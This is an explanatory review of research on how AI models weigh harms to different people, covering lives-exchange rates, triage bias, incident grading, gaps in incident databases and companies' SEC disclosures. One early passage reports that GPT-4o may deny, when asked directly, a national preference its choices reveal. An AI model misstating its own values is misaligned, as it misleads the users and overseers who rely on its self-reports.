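Φ is the standard function for turning such a gap into a probability. The chance is 50% if the two averages are equal and 69% if the gap between them is half the combined spread (the square root in the formula).

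To compare countries, the researchers used outcomes made up of different numbers of lives in each country, and fitted a curve to the scores:

U(N) = a ln N + b

U is the score for N lives, b is the score for one life, and a sets how fast the score rises with the number of lives. Because the curve is logarithmic, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much to the score as going from 10 to 100. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that scores the same as one life in another.

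For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. In the model's choices, lives in the United States also ranked well below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

A rate of ten to one sounds like an extreme preference, but it need not be. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is:

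rate = e^((b₁ − b₂) ÷ a)

If a model picks one Japanese life over one American life 69% of the time and the combined spread is 1, the gap between the two b values is 0.5. The exchange rate is then about 1.6 if a is 1, and about 12 if a is 0.2. The model's preference between the countries is the same in both cases, but in the second it responds much less to the number of people involved. So an extreme exchange rate can come from a strong preference for one country or from a weak response to numbers. In incident grading, a weak response to numbers would be a different fault, because it would lead a model to give ten deaths nearly the same grade as one.

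Mazeika and colleagues argue that such scores reflect a coherent system of values. Their best evidence is that the largest models rarely contradicted themselves, picking A over B, B over C and C over A in less than 1% of the sets of three that the researchers sampled. The evidence that the scores predict behaviour is weaker. When models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest ones named their highest-scoring option a little over 60% of the time.

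### The same choice during a different task

People rarely ask a model directly whose life matters more. The choice is more likely to come up during a task, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task affects the choice. The paper draws on more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama. The models either answered the question on its own or had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

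One part of the experiment compared 15 countries on questions such as which has cooler people or a higher life expectancy. For the larger Llama model, switching between tasks significantly changed the choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in only 10% and changing the model's randomness setting in 5%. Earlier researchers had mainly tested the effects of wording, so they could have missed most of this instability.

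The other part used 50 outcomes, including preventing one death in each of seven world regions. The overall order barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, because outcomes like nuclear war rank near the bottom in every task. The order of the outcomes about human life was much less stable. Between the two tasks that differed most, the correlation for these outcomes averaged 0.71 across the models and was 0.42 for Alibaba's Qwen. For a typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate differed between tasks by a factor of 2.47.

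That figure can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's ten to one. Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's score by another's, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared numbers of lives, and GPT-4o was not among the five models. But the results from Trhlik and colleagues weaken the claim that a model has one fixed exchange rate. All five models also leaned further towards richer countries under the bare question, which Mazeika and colleagues had used, than on average across the tasks.

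None of the tasks involved grading incidents, so a developer who wants to know how a model grades incidents in different countries has to test it on incident reports.

### An hour's delay in 193 countries

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) kept the harm the same and changed only the user's country. Five models each decided, on behalf of a user, whether to accept money for an appointment that would start 60 minutes late. The offers rose from $1 to $25. For each of the 193 United Nations member states, the researchers estimated the amount at which each model switched from refusing to accepting.

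All five models priced the delay higher in Europe than in Africa, at an average of $12.20 versus $7.50. The gap varied a lot between models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, priced the delay at $6.30 for Europeans and $1.10 for Africans, while Mistral Large 3 priced it at $18.50 and $16.50. These results depend partly on the prompt's wording. With one version, Mistral Large 3 gave every country $25, the highest value the method allowed.

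For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the country's average income explained more than 80% of the variation. These two models apparently priced an hour much as an employer would. That is defensible if the payment is meant to replace lost wages. As a measure of severity, it has the same flaw as a dollar threshold, because someone in a poor country loses as much time as someone in a rich one, and a late hospital appointment may do more harm where doctors are scarce.

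Income doesn't fully explain the differences between countries either. Every model gave most Asian countries less than He and colleagues estimated from national output per person. The researchers take no position on what a fair payment would be.

### Patients, plaintiffs and victims of crime

The closest match to the ideal experiment is a medical study. Omar and colleagues wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, changing the patient's background but not the clinical details, and ran them through nine language models. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a press release from the researchers' own institution, describes the study. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six per model for each version of each case. These included triage priority, which resembles an incident grade more than anything else in this research because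 it determines who is seen first.

The models sometimes changed their recommendations when only the patient's background had changed, but no group fared best on every measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that describes the same experiment, reports that the models recommended more scans for rich patients but more urgent care for several marginalised groups. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, found a similarly mixed pattern within one of them, Qwen.

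| What the models judged | Higher for | Lower for |
|---|---|---|
| Lives (GPT-4o) | Pakistan | United States |
| Payment for a delay (five models) | Europe | Africa |
| Advanced scans (nine models) | High-income patients | Low- and middle-income patients |
| Urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments (nine models) | Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ patients | Reference group |
| Transfers (Qwen) | Uninsured patients | Insured patients |
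| Need for pain medication (Qwen) | Men | Women |

GPT-4o's choices favoured lives in a poorer country, while five other models put a lower price on time in poorer countries. This may be because people writing about saving lives often discuss injustice between rich and poor countries, while people writing about the value of time discuss wages. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. A developer can't correct a model by adding a fixed bonus to the grade of every incident in a poor country, because the bonus might offset the bias for lost time but make the bias for deaths worse.

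The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other groups, without a clinical reason, and the extra recommendations may not have benefited those patients. A model that treats a group as fragile might also grade harm to that group as more severe, and a company might respond by restricting a feature that people in the group want to keep.

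Evidence from legal cases is more limited. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models short stories that varied in small details, usually ten times each. In one story, a student lends a classmate her iPad, and in one version the classmate breaks it. On a nine-point scale, the models rated the student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher when she was a victim, compared with 0.5 points higher for people in an earlier experiment. This shows something like sympathy for victims, but the comparison is between a victim and a non-victim, so it doesn't show that the models would favour one victim over another. Liu also didn't ask the models how serious the damage was.

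In another of Liu's stories, employees suffered the same discrimination at either an ordinary company or a prestigious one. The models' average awards were about 1.6 to 3 times higher against the prestigious company, though the awards varied widely from run to run. If this carries over to AI incidents, a model might give a failure a higher grade because a famous company caused it. A comparison of victims therefore has to keep the company the same.

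Three of the five models gave no usable rating for a story about a sexual assault in which the victim had never consented to anything. In an automated grading system, a refusal like that would leave the incident without a grade, and it might never reach the people who handle severe cases.

### Why a choice between lives may not predict a grade

A forced choice magnifies small preferences. The model has to pick one option, and if the two differ only in the country, it can only choose by country. In incident grading, ties are normal. Suppose a model's underlying judgement is 3.3 for a death in one country and 3.1 for an otherwise identical death in another, and it rounds to the nearest level. It might pick the first almost every time in a forced choice, yet grade both as level 3.

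A small preference can still change the grade after rounding. Judgements of 3.6 and 3.4, for example, round to 4 and 3. When judgements are spread evenly across a scale, a shift of 0.2 levels changes the grade of about one report in five.

Grading severity also differs from the task Mazeika and colleagues gave models. They asked which state of the world a model would prefer, while a severity scale comes with definitions. If level 4 is defined as "at least one death", a model that follows the definition has no reason to consider the victim's nationality. Its preferences could influence the grade more when the wording is vague, such as "significant" harm or interference "on a large scale". A real report also contains many details besides the victim's country, and any of them could affect the grade more than the country does.

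Forced choices may be a better guide to priority. An engineer with two open incidents has to deal with one first, and a company might well ask a model which one. That choice is much like the ones in these experiments. A model could therefore give two incidents the same severity level and still consistently put victims from one country second.

### A proposed audit with paired reports

Researchers could test severity grading directly by auditing paired reports. No one is known to have run the study proposed below.

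The audit would start with 200 reports of AI incidents and six versions of each, which makes 1,200 texts. In the baseline version, the victim is an unnamed adult who pays for the product and lives in the company's home country. Each of the other five versions changes one thing:

- The victim uses the free plan.
- The victim is a bystander who has never used the product.
- The victim is 12 years old.
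- The victim lives in a much poorer country.
- The report gives the victim's name, job and family situation.

The bystander version matters because bystanders are common victims. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that 39% of incidents in the AI Incident Database harmed members of the public going about ordinary civic life, such as walking down a street, and 35% harmed users. Some incidents harmed both. Varying the victim's age also has a precedent. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests language models as judges, cites research showing that the victim's age affects decisions in human courts.

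The dataset behind *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* could supply the reports. It has separate ratings for direct harm and for indirect and inferred harm, so the auditors could choose incidents in which the injury is clear. They would need to change names, places and figures, as Liu did, so that a model doesn't recall a famous case. They would also need to drop some incidents that don't make sense with all six victims, such as the loss of a mortgage, which couldn't happen to a 12-year-old.

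Each report should describe the injury completely, including how long it lasted and whether the victim recovered. Otherwise raters will fill the gaps with reasonable guesses, such as that a child suffered more or that someone in a poorer country couldn't get treatment. If raters give the child's injury a higher grade, the auditors should also check whether the company's written scale deliberately gives children more protection before calling the difference a bias.

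Human raters should see only one version of each report, or they will guess the purpose and try to be consistent. With five ratings per text, the audit needs 6,000 ratings, which 150 people could provide by grading 40 reports each. Some raters should live outside the company's home country, because rankings differed so much in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. Some should also have experienced the kind of harm they are grading, because the non-claimants in the research by Dong and colleagues were so poor at judging claimants' views.

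Auditors should have a language model grade each text several times, each time in a new conversation, and in more than one task, such as sorting support tickets and drafting a report for a regulator. They should count refusals as results instead of discarding them.

The first measure is the mean shift for each version:

mean shift = Σ (grade of the changed version − grade of the baseline) ÷ 200

If we guess that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7 levels, the margin of error across all 200 reports is about 0.1 levels.

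The second measure is how often changing the victim moves a report across a reporting threshold, counted separately in each direction. The auditors should also have the baseline version graded twice. If about as many reports cross the threshold between those two gradings as when the victim changes, the crossings are a sign of inconsistent grading rather than bias.

A hypothetical example shows why the audit needs both measures. Suppose a company must report incidents at level 4 or above to a regulator, and 80 of the 200 baseline reports, in which the victim is a paying customer, meet that threshold. When the victim becomes a bystander with the same injury, 30 reports drop one level, 10 rise one level and 160 stay the same. The mean shift is only −0.1 levels. But if 24 of the drops are from level 4 to level 3, and 4 of the rises are from 3 to 4, the company would no longer have to report 24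 of the original 80 incidents (30%), and would have to report 4 others.

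## Whose failures are graded low, recorded and answered

Until someone runs such an audit, evidence about real incidents has to come from records that people kept for other reasons. Operators grade outages on their status pages, volunteers collect news stories about AI failures in databases, and some of those stories mention what the company did afterwards. Harm can be overlooked at each stage because an engineer graded it low, no database included it, or nobody responded.

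### Operators' grades and users' complaints

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) collects records of failures at cloud, web and gaming services, mostly ordinary outages rather than AI failures. The records come from operators' status pages, from sites such as Outage Report, where users complain that a service is down, and from counts of online game players, which fall when a server breaks. The researchers converted the records to severity scores between 0 and 1. Most failures were of low severity in the web operators' records but of medium severity in the user reports and player counts.

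One reason, the researchers suggest, is that a failure may mostly hit light users, who are numerous but make few requests each. An operator watching total traffic would see only a small dip. Suppose a service has 1,000 heavy users who each send 1,000 requests a day, and 50,000 light users who each send two. If a fault cuts off every light user, 98% of people lose the service but requests fall by only 9%. Requests would fall by the same amount if the fault cut off just 100 heavy users, or 0.2% of people.

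Automatic alarms can also miss failures that affect only a small group. Chen and colleagues reproduce a Microsoft alarm that raises a high-severity incident when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. If an alarm like this covered a whole service, a group that sends 3% of the requests could lose access completely without setting it off.

The light-user explanation is plausible, but Talluri and colleagues didn't measure who was affected, and part of the gap may come from how they built the scores. The operators' score combines the operator's own severity label with the number of services affected. The users' score depends on how many people complained, with the smallest 5% of bursts of complaints scored 0, the largest 5% scored 1, and the rest in between. A users' score of 0.5 therefore means a mid-sized burst of complaints, which isn't equivalent to an operators' score of 0.5.

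The two sets of data also cover different failures. The web user reports are about services such as Netflix, WhatsApp and Instagram, while the operators' reports come from companies such as Slack and Atlassian. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, is the only web service listed in both. A failure that nobody complains about can still appear on a status page, but it can't appear in the user data. Leaving out such failures would raise the average severity in the user data even if users and operators agreed on how severe the rest were.

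A fairer test is to compare a company's own failure reports with those of its users. GitHub reported five major failures, and four of them coincided with user reports, as did eight failures it had graded minor. For Amazon's AWS, two of four major failures and ten minor ones coincided with user reports. Each company had therefore graded as minor most of the 12 failures that its users also reported. Many other minor failures drew no complaints, which suggests that the label was often right. The numbers are too small to support further conclusions, and they don't show which users complained.

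User reports also have gaps. When GitHub failed on 13 July 2020, its engineers began investigating at 4:06 a.m. Universal Time, but no complaints reached the reporting site until later. Talluri and colleagues explain that it was early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States, where most GitHub users live. But it was mid-morning in India and midday in China, and programmers there may have had trouble without reporting it on an English-language complaints site.

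The number of complaints can also fall sharply. Users filed 1,084 reports about 23 failures in the year before Twitter's new owner took the company private, and 199 reports about 13 failures in the year after. Talluri and colleagues take this as a sign that the service stayed reliable despite mass layoffs, since the number of daily users fell much less than the number of reports. It could also mean that the people most likely to complain had left or given up complaining. Twitter no longer had a status page by then, so there was no company record to compare with the users' reports.

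In the operators' data, long failures tended to have low grades, whereas in the user reports and player counts, longer failures were slightly more severe. The operators' pattern fits the finding from Microsoft that low-severity incidents stay open longest. A low grade may cause the delay, or operators may tolerate a long fault because it is mild. Either way, a scale that ignores duration will miss some of the harm to the people affected.

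### Which failures researchers study

The grade also affects what people learn from failures. Of the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% were failed deployments, and 14.5% were "invalid inference", meaning the model ran normally but produced poor or inappropriate output.

The last figure could easily mislead readers about how often AI services give harmful answers. Bad answers don't produce error messages, and Chen and colleagues note that users often have to report them. If engineers tend to give these reports low grades, bad answers make up more than 14.5% of all incidents. The study doesn't break down the lower grades, so readers can't check this.

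Relying on people's reports has drawbacks too. Microsoft's engineers resolved incidents more slowly when a person rather than a monitor had reported them, partly because monitors often attach repair instructions. Human reports also went to the wrong team more often. But they were less likely to be false alarms, at 6.6% compared with 11.0% for monitors, so on these figures engineers would be wrong to dismiss customers' complaints as noise.

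Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 at a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. On Microsoft's scale, where 0 is the worst, 129 were grade 2. The other 27 were grade 2.5, a local label for equally serious incidents that staff resolved during business hours. The researchers left out lower grades to avoid "diluting analysis with low signal events", and acknowledge that this may bias their results.

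The bias is easiest to see with rarely used parts of the service. The researchers warn that monitoring can miss problems there and recommend alarms that adjust to low traffic. Yet low traffic accounts for only about one of the 156 incidents. A fault that affects few people's requests is unlikely to get a high grade, so a study of high-grade incidents will rarely include one, however common such faults are.

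Engineers' fixes can also favour some customers. One fix that Ranganathan and colleagues describe gives high-priority customers separate capacity, so that other people's traffic can't slow them down. They report that afterwards fewer requests were rejected and damage spread less widely. The study doesn't show how customers without separate capacity fared.

Severe incidents are usually better documented, but researchers could add a random sample of the rest with little extra work. If Chen and colleagues had also read 200 low-severity tickets, they could have estimated, to within about seven percentage points, what share involved harmful answers. They could also have checked whether any looked wrongly graded.

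### Six filters between a harm and a database entry

Public databases don't depend on a company's grades, but they have filters of their own. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* lists six conditions that an incident must meet to get in:

1. The harm is detectable.
2. Someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
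5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The researchers point out that biases at these steps multiply. Suppose one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six steps and another has a 70% chance. About 53% of the first kind will reach the database but only 12% of the second, a gap of more than four to one.

The researchers think a harm is most likely to get through the filters if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and if the victim is an individual who has money, speaks good English and can make themselves heard. They give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. That harm would probably be lost, because nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. The researchers based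 this ordering on judgement, as they have no measured rates for each filter.

They do provide one estimate of how many failures can go unrecorded. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on how many people use chatbots, they calculated that American users had about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which the user sought support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. For the same year, the AI Incident Database had six entries about individual people, and the OECD's monitor had three after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

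The estimate of 4 million counts bad responses, not injuries, and most of those responses may have led to nothing. It also depends on the assumption that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. The databases mostly contain cases in which someone was physically hurt, but a person who followed bad advice, suffered and told nobody would appear in neither.

Counting entries is also a poor way to count victims. Two entries in the AI Incident Database summarised harm to many people, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its users. Mostly because of those two entries, the estimated number of harmful conversations covered by the database rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025.

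### Children in the databases

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. The incidents came from the OECD's monitor (1,143), the AIAAIC repository (141) and the AI Incident Database (47). For each incident, the researchers recorded one kind of harm to the child, one kind of harm to society and one main cause.

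The most common specific harm to children was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation, with 131. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 incidents and self-harm for 69. Many of the children had never used the AI system involved. In Almendralejo, Spain, for example, students used an app to turn ordinary photos of female classmates into fake nudes.

These numbers don't show that sexualisation harms more children than compulsive use does. Jiao and colleagues warn that news reports favour acute events that are easy to explain and that someone can sue over. A fake nude has a date, a victim and often a police report. Dependence on a chatbot develops slowly, with no single event to report, and a child's parents may not notice it for months. The researchers recorded no incidents for two types of harm in their scheme, desensitisation and stigmatisation of an individual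 child, perhaps partly because they recorded only one harm per child.

The coding adds uncertainty. Two researchers coded the incidents independently, and the team checked their agreement on 150 of them. Agreement was 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for the cause, where 1 is perfect agreement. By the usual standard, both scores support only tentative conclusions. In 112 incidents, the reports didn't contain enough information to say how the child was harmed.

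The study also has no adult comparison group and no company severity grades. It shows what kinds of harm to children become public, but it can't show whether companies treat an injury to a child as more serious than the same injury to an adult.

### The countries that fill the databases

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted AIAAIC incidents by country as of May 2024. The United States accounted for 424 of 905 incidents, or 46.9%. The United Kingdom had 59, China 53 and India 21. India has about four times as many people as the United States, so the United States had more than 80 times as many entries per person as India.

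Much of that gap could be real. American companies built many of the best-known AI systems, and Americans started using them early. The country field covers both where an incident originated and whom it reached, so an American product that harmed people in Kenya might count as American. But part of the gap surely comes from who collects the incidents. Four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and the most common sources were American and British news outlets such as The Guardian and The New York Times.

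Agarwal and Nene found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC had the fields needed to compare victims across countries. The first recorded who was harmed but not the country, while the second recorded the country but had no matching field for the people harmed. Agarwal and Nene also found it hard to judge an incident's severity from either database. To learn whether equally bad injuries in Lagos and London were equally likely to be recorded, a researcher would have had to collect most of the data from scratch.

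### How strongly the news favours some countries

Research on natural disasters gives an idea of how large the geographic bias in news can be. It isn't evidence about AI, but the bias is easier to measure for disasters because someone other than a journalist usually counts the dead.

The best-known result comes from Eisensee and Strömberg's 2007 study of American television news from 1968 to 2002. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the study as finding that a disaster in Africa may need 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage. The coverage affected how much aid the victims received.

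Cai and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer data. They matched 470 disasters and terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020 to 27,441 articles in English, Spanish and French, then tested which features of a country predicted coverage. In the American press, the death toll was the strongest predictor of coverage for disasters. Countries with a higher national output (GDP) also got more coverage, and after accounting for GDP, the study found no significant difference between disasters in Africa and Europe. By their estimate, a disaster in Nigeria had to kill ten times as many people as one in Russia to get equal attention, and a terrorist attack had to kill 21 times as many.

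Whether editors overlook people because of their continent or their economy matters to anyone trying to correct the bias, because a correction by continent would do nothing for poor countries in Asia. The estimates are rough because they cover only six months, during which the pandemic dominated the news, and the researchers filled in missing death tolls with an average. There are also exceptions. The eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines, with one recorded death, got almost as many articles as Cyclone Amphan did in India, where it killed 90 people.

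It is also hard to know what fair coverage would look like. In *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026) analysed German newspaper coverage of landslides abroad from 2000 to 2024. They grouped the articles into bursts of coverage and compared these with a database of recorded disasters and a model that estimates how often landslides happen.

| Region | Share of German news coverage | Share of recorded landslides | Share of modelled landslides |
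|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 36% | 8% | 8% |
| Asia | 32% | 53% | 58% |
| Americas | 23% | 27% | 26% |
| Africa | 6% | 9% | 4% |

Madureira and colleagues offer an explanation for Europe's large share that doesn't involve bias. German papers probably report small landslides nearby, such as one that blocks a road in Austria, while the disaster database leaves out small events. If the model is accurate, this can't fully explain Europe's large share, because the model should include landslides of every size and Europe's share in it is still only 8%. German papers underreported African landslides relative to the disaster database but overreported them relative to the model.

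AI incident databases mostly lack any such comparison, so nobody can calculate an equivalent of the 40-to-1 ratio for them. The bias could be smaller, since a faulty chatbot used worldwide can make news wherever it fails. It could also be larger, because some AI harms are harder to notice than a landslide. A person refused a loan, for example, may never learn that software made the decision. Road crashes are the most promising starting point, because American regulators publish reports on individual crashes. A researcher could check which of those crashes reached the AI Incident Database and whether that depended on who the victim was.

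### Who gets a response

An AI failure can be recorded in a database without anyone answering for the harm. *From Incidents to Insights* examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Of these, 34% harmed vulnerable individuals, meaning people who suffered because of a characteristic such as age or poverty. That is close to the share that harmed users and slightly below the share that harmed the public.

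Only 48 of the 962 incidents (5%) had a news report that the database's editors had tagged as a response. The tag was meant for public statements by the companies responsible, but most of the tagged reports were something else. Many described what parents, police or politicians had done. Others quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist's question, often by blaming a customer or supplier.

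Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the AI made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents that drew responses. Most such incidents involved deepfakes. When students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nudes of female classmates, the case drew 21 tagged responses, including calls for new laws, but none came from the maker of the software.

The researchers also report tentatively that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do. The comparison covers companies that both built and ran the AI system, and is based on very few cases.

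| Who was harmed | Incidents described | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Users, with authorities involved | 3 | Authorities held the company to account, for example under data protection law |
| Users, without authorities involved | 4 | Mostly statements or temporary changes to a feature |
| An organisation | 1 | Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month |

Excluding the three cases in which the authorities stepped in leaves five. Even if all four responses to users were trivial, one inquiry among five cases is weak evidence that the type of victim matters, because the inquiry would occur in the organisation's case one time in five by chance.

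The researchers illustrate the contrast with another Microsoft case. In 2016 the company's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Microsoft responded with a blog post, which sounds weaker than an inquiry, but it also took Tay offline, and that did more to stop the harm. The two cases happened at different times and involved different failures, so the victim's status is only one possible reason for the different responses.

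The finding could still be right, since an organisation has lawyers and a press office and may be a business partner the company wants to keep. Testing it properly would require dozens of incidents with similar harm, half of them affecting organisations, and a record of what each company did privately and publicly.

The paper's count of responses is also inconsistent. It gives 163 tagged reports in one place, but elsewhere says that five "out of the 64 reports" were proper official responses. It also says that 97% of tagged reports didn't meet the definition, which fits 163 but not 64, so 163 is probably correct. A third figure, 638, seems to be the total number of news reports about the 48 incidents. These inconsistencies don't affect the comparison between organisations and users, but they are a reason to be cautious about quoting percentages of responses.

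Governments often used AI that harmed members of the public, sometimes through wrongful arrest, but the paper reports only one response to such incidents, in Detroit, where police changed their use of face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. When Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, reporters were more willing to blame Tesla than they were after other crashes, which people usually blame on the driver. Sympathy for police and firefighters may have contributed, but repeatedly hitting large parked vehicles is also good evidence of a defect, regardless of who is inside them.

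An incident with no response recorded in the database may still have received one. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, almost all their sources are in English, and a company can apologise or pay compensation without telling the press.

### Harm nobody reported and harm somebody ranked low

A company might give bystanders less attention than customers because it never hears about the incidents that harm them, or because it hears about those incidents but grades them low. Suppose 100 customers and 100 bystanders suffer similar injuries in separate incidents, and the company investigates only the incidents it grades as severe. The table shows two ways bystanders could get a quarter as many investigations as customers.

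| | Customers | Bystanders, if most don't report | Bystanders, if the company ranks them low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Known to the company | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Graded severe and investigated | 40 | 10 | 10 |

If most bystanders don't report, the company's grading is even-handed, because half of the known incidents in each group get a severe grade. The remedy is a complaints channel that doesn't require an account. If the company gives low grades to incidents that harm bystanders, that channel would mostly produce more low-grade tickets, so the company would have to change its grading scale instead. The number of investigations alone isn't enough to choose between these remedies.

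The records described above differ in which of these problems they can reveal. GitHub's minor outages and Microsoft's low-severity tickets were known to the operator, so their grades reflect somebody's decision, which may well have been correct. The borrowers in the credit-scoring example would never have reached anyone who could grade their loss. OpenAI's figures on conversations about suicide don't fit neatly with either group. The company knew roughly how many users were at risk and published the proportion, but publishing a proportion doesn't require anyone to grade individual cases as incidents.

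An incident's absence from a public database is even harder to interpret, because a company can grade an incident as severe and not disclose it. Meta gave its data exposure the second-highest grade, but the OECD's monitor lists it only because somebody showed the internal report to a journalist. Filings to investors omit incidents for other reasons.

Companies already have most of the information needed to tell unreported harm from harm that was reported but graded low. A ticket usually records who raised the problem and when, the first grade it got, and whether anyone changed that grade. If it also recorded whether the injured person was a customer, another user or a bystander, an auditor could take a list of injuries that courts or journalists had confirmed, check how many of each group's injuries appear in the company's system, and compare the grades of those that do.

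## Which harms companies disclose to investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish the main risks to their business every year, and many now include risks from AI. The legal test is financial materiality, which means a company must disclose what a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold its shares. Harm to people other than investors counts only if it could cost the company money, for example through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

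Impact materiality is a broader test that also requires a company to disclose how it affects other people, even if those effects never cost it money. Suppose a company's chatbot wrongly tells 10,000 people that they don't qualify for a benefit. If nobody sues and no customer leaves, financial materiality may not require the company to disclose the error, but impact materiality would. The European Union's sustainability reporting rules require both, which is called double materiality.

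Financial materiality also depends on the size of the company. A $50 million settlement is 10% of annual profit for a company that earns $500 million a year but 0.1% for one that earns $50 billion, even if the victims' injuries are identical.

Companies describe these risks in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. They update that section in quarterly reports and announce major events in shorter "current" reports. According to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), false or incomplete filings can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges.

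### How to match an incident to a filing

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies. The incidents date from 2016 to September 2026 and come from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. The comparison has three steps:

1. Label each incident with one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Also label who was harmed and which companies provided or deployed the system.
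2. Find the passages about AI in the companies' Risk Factors sections, and label them with the same 24 types.
3. Check whether the company had disclosed the incident's risk type when the incident began, and whether it did so in its next annual or quarterly report.

In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors that its AI might produce "harmful content", so the incident counts as disclosed. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet didn't disclose that type of risk beforehand or afterwards, so the incident counts as "missed".

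Of the 9,001 incidents, 2,230 involved a company that files with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings from both before and after the incident. For 950 of the 1,901 (50%), companies did not disclose the risk type in either period. They disclosed it both before and after the incident for 845, only after for 99, and only before for seven.

| Incidents | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Harmed individuals or organisations | 41% |
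| Harmed groups of people | 53% |
| Harmed society as a whole | 78% |
| System failures (errors, malfunctions and attacks on AI systems) | 33% |
| Social system harms (damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power) | 98% |

Disclosure also varied with the company's role. Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 58% of incidents in which they only provided the AI system, but for 24% of those in which they only deployed it. Someone harmed by a company that deployed another company's AI is therefore less likely to find that kind of harm in the deployer's filings.

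### The victim or the kind of harm?

The type of victim overlaps with the type of harm, so the first three rows of the table don't establish that companies overlook harm because its victims are spread across society. Of the 169 social system harms, 63 affected society as a whole, but companies missed nearly all 169 regardless of who was harmed. Alphabet's filings didn't cover the kind of harm done to the Turkish news outlets, even though the outlets were identifiable organisations that had lost income.

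How much this overlap explains depends on how many incidents harmed society. If there were 100, companies missed 78 of them, including about 62 social system harms. They would then have missed 16 of the 37 incidents involving other types of harm, or 43%, about the same as for individuals and organisations. If there were 200, they would have missed 69% of the incidents involving other types of harm, and the type of victim might matter in its own right. The published data include both labels, so anyone can compare different victims of the same type of harm.

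Changes over time also suggest that the type of victim isn't decisive. Before 2024, companies missed 85% of incidents in which AI demeaned or misrepresented groups of people, or exposed them to toxic content. Since then they have missed only 3% (2 of 62). The victims were still groups, but warnings about bias had become common. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites a study that found the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning AI bias rose from 70 to 146 in a year.

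Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when someone can hold them liable for it. A person whose privacy a company violates can often complain to a regulator or claim compensation, but no individual can sue over public debate becoming less reliable. Scams also fit this explanation. Their victims are often easy to identify, but companies' disclosures missed 42% of these incidents, perhaps because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

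Amazon's record fits less well. In 2018 a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. Injured workers can usually claim compensation, but Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents. The costs may have been too small to matter to investors in such a large company, but the researchers can't test this because they have no data on what any incident cost.

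### Could chance or a few companies explain the gap?

If a company warns investors about many types of risk, its warnings will match many incidents by chance. To measure this, the researchers shuffled the risk types 1,000 times among each company's incidents from the same year.

| | Disclosed in advance | Disclosed in advance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 62% | 54% |
| Social system harms | 1% | 29% |

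The gap is 61 percentage points in the real data and 25 in the shuffled data, so differences between companies and years could account for about 25 points, but not for the rest. The test provides strong evidence that companies leave out social system harms, but much weaker evidence that they are good at anticipating system failures, where the real figure is only eight points above the shuffled one.

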